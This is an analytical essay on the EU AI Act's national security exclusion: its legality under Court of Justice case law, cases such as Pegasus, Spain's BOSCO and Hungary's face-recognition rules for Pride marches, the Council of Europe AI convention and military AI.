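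Supervision is now more divided. Under the original Act, data protection authorities or equally independent bodies supervise police and migration systems. The amendment gives the AI Office, part of the Commission, sole charge of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It makes an exception for systems that police and border authorities provide themselves. If a company sells police a system based on its own model, the AI Office will supervise the company and the national authority will supervise the police. When the AI Office needs access to a public authority's data or system, the national authority must assist it.

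Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights must now request documents through the supervisory authority, which has to provide them without undue delay. These bodies keep any powers under other laws to ask the police directly. Police and other deployers may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in a system.

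The amendment banned AI that produces sexual images of real people without their consent and AI that produces child sexual abuse material. Both bans apply from 2 December 2026. Authorities may still generate abuse material to investigate crimes if national law allows it. The legislators changed other parts of Article 2 but not the scope exclusion in Article 2(3).

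## Whether the national security exclusion is lawful and what harm it could do

The 2026 amendments did not change Article 2(3), so if anyone narrows the exclusion soon, it will probably be the Court of Justice. Critics argue that excluding national security conflicts with the Court's case law, but this argument is weaker than it looks. They also expect governments to abuse the exclusion. That fear is better founded, although Hungary's face-recognition law, which campaigners cite as a warning, did not rely on the exclusion.

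### The conflict with the Court's case law

Plixavra Vogiatzoglou makes the legal objection on Verfassungsblog. Part of it was already in ECNL's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, the 2022 paper in which the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law proposed its own wording for the clause. The argument runs as follows:

1. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court held that a national security aim does not by itself take a measure outside EU law, and that rules imposing duties on private companies stay within it.
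2. Article 2(3) excludes national security systems whoever develops or uses them, including private companies.
3. The Court's case law ranks above a regulation such as the AI Act.
4. Article 2(3) therefore conflicts with higher law.

The description of the 2020 ruling is accurate. The Court of Justice of the EU held that the directive on privacy in electronic communications applied to the laws that made telecoms companies retain customers' data. A national security purpose "cannot render EU law inapplicable", in the words ECNL quotes. Vogiatzoglou takes the judgment to mean that only government activity involving no private company falls outside EU law.

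Article 2(3) covers private companies, but it exempts their systems from the AI Act, and other EU law still applies. Suppose an intelligence service has a phone company run software that searches customers' call records for terrorist contacts. If the software has no other purpose, the company does not have to follow the AI Act, but it must still follow the privacy directive, like the companies in *La Quadrature du Net*.

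Vogiatzoglou treats the case law as part of EU primary law, meaning the treaties and the principles that override ordinary legislation, but it is doubtful that all of it has that rank. Vogiatzoglou is right about the Court's interpretation of Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which is that a government cannot escape an EU law that applies to it merely by citing national security. But the ruling on private companies mainly interprets the privacy directive, which has its own exclusion for state security. The Court understood that exclusion to mean the state's own activities. An interpretation of a directive ranks no higher than the directive, and the legislators may word a later law differently. They did so in the AI Act by adding "regardless of the type of entity".

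The judgment also does not oblige the Parliament and the Council to extend every law to companies' national security work. They left scientific research out of the AI Act too, although the Union could have regulated it. The Court therefore has little reason to annul the clause on this ground.

The same case law is much more damaging to the governments' claim that Article 4(2) required the exclusion. If the treaty had put companies' security work beyond EU law, the Court could not have applied a directive to it, so the exclusion was the governments' choice. EDRi's *The AI Act isn't enough* (2025), by the Slovenian group Danes je nov dan, likewise argues that the treaty does not demand a complete exclusion.

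The Court is more likely to narrow the clause than to strike it down. In *SpaceNet and Telekom Deutschland* (2022), it held that before a state may order companies to retain everyone's data for a limited time, the state must face a national security threat that is "genuine and present or foreseeable" and supported by concrete circumstances. Prabu and Wisniak (2026), who both work for ECNL, suggest in *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* that campaigners ask courts to apply such conditions to Article 2(3). But they list as an open question whether rulings about electronic communications extend to AI systems.

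If they do, France may have to justify a 2024 law that authorises an experimental algorithm to detect foreign interference. The parliamentary intelligence committee called such interference an "omnipresent and lasting threat", which is close to the Court's description of risks to public security as general and permanent. France could answer that foreign interference threatens the state itself and so meets the Court's definition of national security.

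Getting such a question before the Court will be hard. The two-month deadline for seeking annulment of the Act passed in 2024, so a case would normally have to start in a national court. Someone would first have to find out that a secret system had affected them.

### The case for leaving security and defence out

Recital 24, in the copy published by the consultancy DATUREX, adds a practical reason to the treaty-based one. It refers to the "specific nature and operational needs" of national security work and to the national rules that already govern it. An intelligence service cannot disclose in a public register how it tracks foreign agents.

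Secrecy alone does not justify a full exclusion. The Act already protects police secrets with a closed register and security-cleared inspectors, and the legislators could have given intelligence services similar or stronger exceptions. Governments might still have refused, since the Commission can see the closed register and few of them want an EU institution to know what their spies use. That is a reason to drop registration, but less clearly a reason to drop testing. ECNL points out that the Act's requirements are basic and mostly ensure that systems are accurate, robust and secure, which an intelligence service should want anyway.

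The case for excluding military AI is stronger. From 2021 the Council argued that public international law was the "more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force and other military activities. International humanitarian law, the branch that governs armed conflict, requires forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and forbids attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm. The AI Act has no comparable rules because it was written for products such as recruitment software. But humanitarian law barely covers surveillance in peacetime, and although many states must review the legality of new weapons, they do so without an outside inspector.

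ECNL accepted that some military exclusion was necessary, but proposed limiting it to operations that military forces carry out under the Union's common foreign and security policy. It also proposed that the recital mention humanitarian law, human rights law and NATO's principles for responsible AI. Taken literally, the proposal would have applied the Act to a country's purely national defence, which no government was likely to accept.

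In September 2023, more than 60 organisations signed Amnesty International's open letter *The AI Act Must Protect the Rule of Law*, which ECNL drafted with the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) and the European Civic Forum. The signatories agreed that national security can sometimes justify restricting rights, but wanted each departure from the Act assessed case by case. The compromise wording of late 2023, which only preserved national competences, would have come close to this. The signatories did not say who should make the assessment, which is the hardest question because the assessor would need access to secret systems before the services used them.

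### Pegasus and the stretching of the label

ECNL argued in 2022 that nobody can define in advance which technologies are made exclusively for national security. Its example was Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments. Pegasus was nominally a national security tool, but authorities also used it for what they called law enforcement, and abused it there too. According to a letter signed by Amnesty International and others, its targets in some EU member states included journalists, civil society and opposition politicians.

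The final wording partly answers the objection, because the exclusion depends on each sale or use, not on the technology. An AI tool with a history like that of Pegasus would come under the Act once police used it in an ordinary criminal inquiry. Spying on an opposition politician would not become national security work just because a minister called it that. But outsiders would seldom learn of either use.

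Pegasus is also an imperfect test of the exclusion, because spyware need not be an AI system and the Act does not ban breaking into phones. Removing the exclusion would therefore not have stopped the abuse. The affair does show that some governments will use national security as a cover for political surveillance.

Prabu and Wisniak describe governments stretching the term "national security" even further. Spain uses a program called BOSCO to decide who gets help with electricity bills. In 2018 Civio, a civil society organisation, asked for the program's source code, and the government refused, citing national security. Serbia, which is not in the EU, gave the same reason for refusing to show its equality commissioner an algorithm used for welfare benefits. Neither refusal relied on the AI Act, and no sensible reading of the exclusion would cover a benefits program. Still, a government that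 cites national security to keep a benefits program secret may well cite it when dealing with protests.

Danes je nov dan fears this, and adds that even the possibility of surveillance could keep people away from demonstrations. The other worry is the use of AI at borders. Governments have less room to rely on the exclusion there, at least for screening air passengers, because the EU directive on passenger records covers serious crime as well as terrorism, and software that screens for both does not serve national security exclusively.

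Another objection, from Vogiatzoglou, is that a company selling to both the police and an intelligence service will have to develop at least two systems, one that complies with the Act and one that does not. This overstates the problem, because the company can sell the compliant system to both. It needs a second version only if the service wants something the Act forbids, or if skipping compliance saves more than maintaining a second product costs. She herself doubts that separate systems would be profitable, and suggests that the exclusion may serve "more as a power play" than as a rule that anyone uses. That is plausible for ordinary commercial software, but less reassuring for the prohibited practices, where no compliant version exists.

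### Hungary's face-recognition law

In March 2025 Viktor Orbán's government changed the law to let police ban events, such as Pride marches, that depict or promote homosexuality or gender change to people under 18. eucrim's *Hungary* reports that anyone attending a banned event risked a fine of up to €500, and that the authorities could use face recognition against people suspected of any petty offence. A state forensic centre has collected facial data from identity cards and driving licences since 2015. Euronews (2025) reports that an algorithm searches this database for a match when police ask, but that experts doubted the authorities had the technical means to monitor the march.

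AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, argued that using facial recognition at Pride would break the AI Act, because the exceptions to the ban on live identification do not include prosecuting petty offences. A Commission spokesperson was more cautious, saying that legality would depend on whether police used it live or retrospectively, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*.

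The difference between live identification and searches of recordings helped Hungary, because the ban on live identification already applied but the Act's duties for searches of recordings did not yet apply. If police had filmed the march and searched the database a week later, they would not have breached those duties, though they might well have breached data protection law or the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.

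The government justified the law as child protection. Prabu and Wisniak noted in February 2026 that Hungary had not invoked the national security exclusion for its face recognition, although they thought it easily could. Its legal claim would have been very weak, since walking in a parade does not threaten to destabilise the state. The case is better evidence of weak enforcement than of harm from the exclusion. Heise online's *Pride parades* reported that a Commission spokesperson said in March 2025 that it would not hesitate to act. Six months later, three organisations were urging it to open infringement proceedings, according to ECNL's *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act* (2025), and Prabu and Wisniak described the same demand as still current in February 2026. Hungary had published its law, whereas a secret programme under Article 2(3) would be much harder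 to challenge.

Orbán then lost the election of 12 April 2026 to Péter Magyar. Nine days later the Court of Justice ruled that Hungary's 2021 law restricting minors' access to depictions of homosexuality and transgender identities violated EU law, and for the first time in any case it found a breach of the Union's founding values. Wahl (2026), in *Hungary*, also records that on 4 June prosecutors dropped their charges against the organisers of the Budapest and Pécs marches.

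The face-recognition rule stayed in force after the government that wrote it left office. RTL's *A Pride-törvény módosítását és az azonos neműek házasságát is megvitatná a kormány* (2026) reported on 9 June that Magyar was ready to amend the legislation on Pride if professional bodies or civil groups thought it necessary. HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026) reports that six organisations soon asked the government to restore the face-recognition law to its earlier form and then consult the public on which offences are serious enough to justify the technology. Police let the march of 27 June go ahead, although the law allowing a ban was still in force, as Népszava's *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot* (2026) noted.

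In September Human Rights Watch's *Reforms to Hungary's Anti-LGBT Laws Welcome, but More to Do* (2026) called the new government's reforms important but unfinished. On 13 October the Hungarian parliament voted to remove anti-LGBTQ+ provisions, according to Euronews' *Hungary MPs vote to cut anti-LGBTQ+ legislation from Orbán-era law* (2026). It is unclear whether the reforms also repealed the power to use face recognition for petty offences.

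### The law that still applies

Several other laws still apply to AI used for national security. *Packed with loopholes* (2024), by ECNL with Liberties and the European Civic Forum, therefore goes too far when it calls national security under the Act a largely "digital rights-free zone".

EU data protection law also excludes national security, but the Court's case law limits that exclusion to purely governmental activity. Vogiatzoglou infers that the law still covers an AI system if private companies or the police originally collected the data. If an intelligence service obtains footage from a shopping centre and runs face recognition on it, EU data protection law applies, and so does the EU Charter, which binds member states only when they implement EU law. If the service uses its own cameras and software, neither may apply. The service would still have to respect the national constitution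 and the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds every member state and does not exclude national security.

The Dutch digital rights lawyer Anton Ekker expects the exemptions to have little practical effect. He told Maggiore and colleagues that it is "not correct" to assume that whatever the Act exempts is allowed, because national constitutions protect fundamental rights. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches the legal and ethical issues of AI at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, replied that oversight mostly begins after a violation. People affected by public-sector AI are also often vulnerable, and may be unable to complain or may doubt that anyone would listen.

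Both are right, but about different points. Spain's Supreme Court did order the government to disclose the BOSCO source code, as Ekker would expect, but only in 2025, seven years after Civio requested it, and Civio at least knew that BOSCO existed. The AI Act's duties to test and document a system apply before anyone uses it, and the laws that still cover excluded systems only partly replace those duties. Data protection law also has no list of banned AI practices, so, as ECNL notes, enforcing it usually takes litigation over general principles.

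National parliaments could fill much of this gap, because Article 2(3) does not stop them from imposing similar duties on their own services. Danes je nov dan has asked Slovenia to define narrowly when its authorities may use AI for national security, to list all public-sector systems in a public register, and to suspend any system found to violate fundamental rights. A public register of intelligence tools is unrealistic, but a secret register open to a parliamentary oversight committee would be easier to defend.

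### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU and has more members, adopted a convention on AI in 2024. Under Article 3(2), states need not apply the convention to activities "related to" protecting their national security interests. This is broader than the AI Act's exclusion, because the activities need not serve national security exclusively. If the police and an intelligence service searched camera footage together, for example, the state could probably keep the intelligence service's part outside the convention.

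The convention is stricter than the AI Act in two respects. A state may choose to apply it to national security, and if it does not, its activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. Article 2(3) of the AI Act sets no such condition. These obligations already bind the states, which narrows the difference. Vogiatzoglou finds the exception especially hard to justify in a treaty from the organisation that produced the European Convention on Human Rights.

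ECNL believes that the AI Act "tipped the scales" in favour of the convention's exemption. The Act may have helped, but EDRi's *Potential loopholes in the AI Act could allow use of intrusive tech* (2023), another ECNL article, shows that negotiators on both texts were already considering exclusions for national security and defence in September 2023. EU governments took part in both negotiations and may simply have wanted exclusions in both texts.

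### The Parliament and military AI

The convention leaves out national defence altogether, so neither it nor the AI Act regulates military AI. Members of the European Parliament have since called for international agreements modelled on arms control, though more for powerful AI in general than for weapons. In a debate on 22 October 2026, the German member Sergey Lagodinsky proposed a "strategic AI restraint treaty" that would include the United States and China. Axel Voss, a German conservative, wanted international inspections like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, with mandatory testing before systems enter the market. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, also reports that the constitutional affairs committee had backed an agreement inspired by nuclear non-proliferation earlier that month.

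Tests before market entry would not cover a system that an army builds for itself. A restraint treaty might cover it if the treaty limited what states may develop as well as what companies may sell. But governments would have to negotiate that treaty, and they insisted on keeping defence out of the AI Act.
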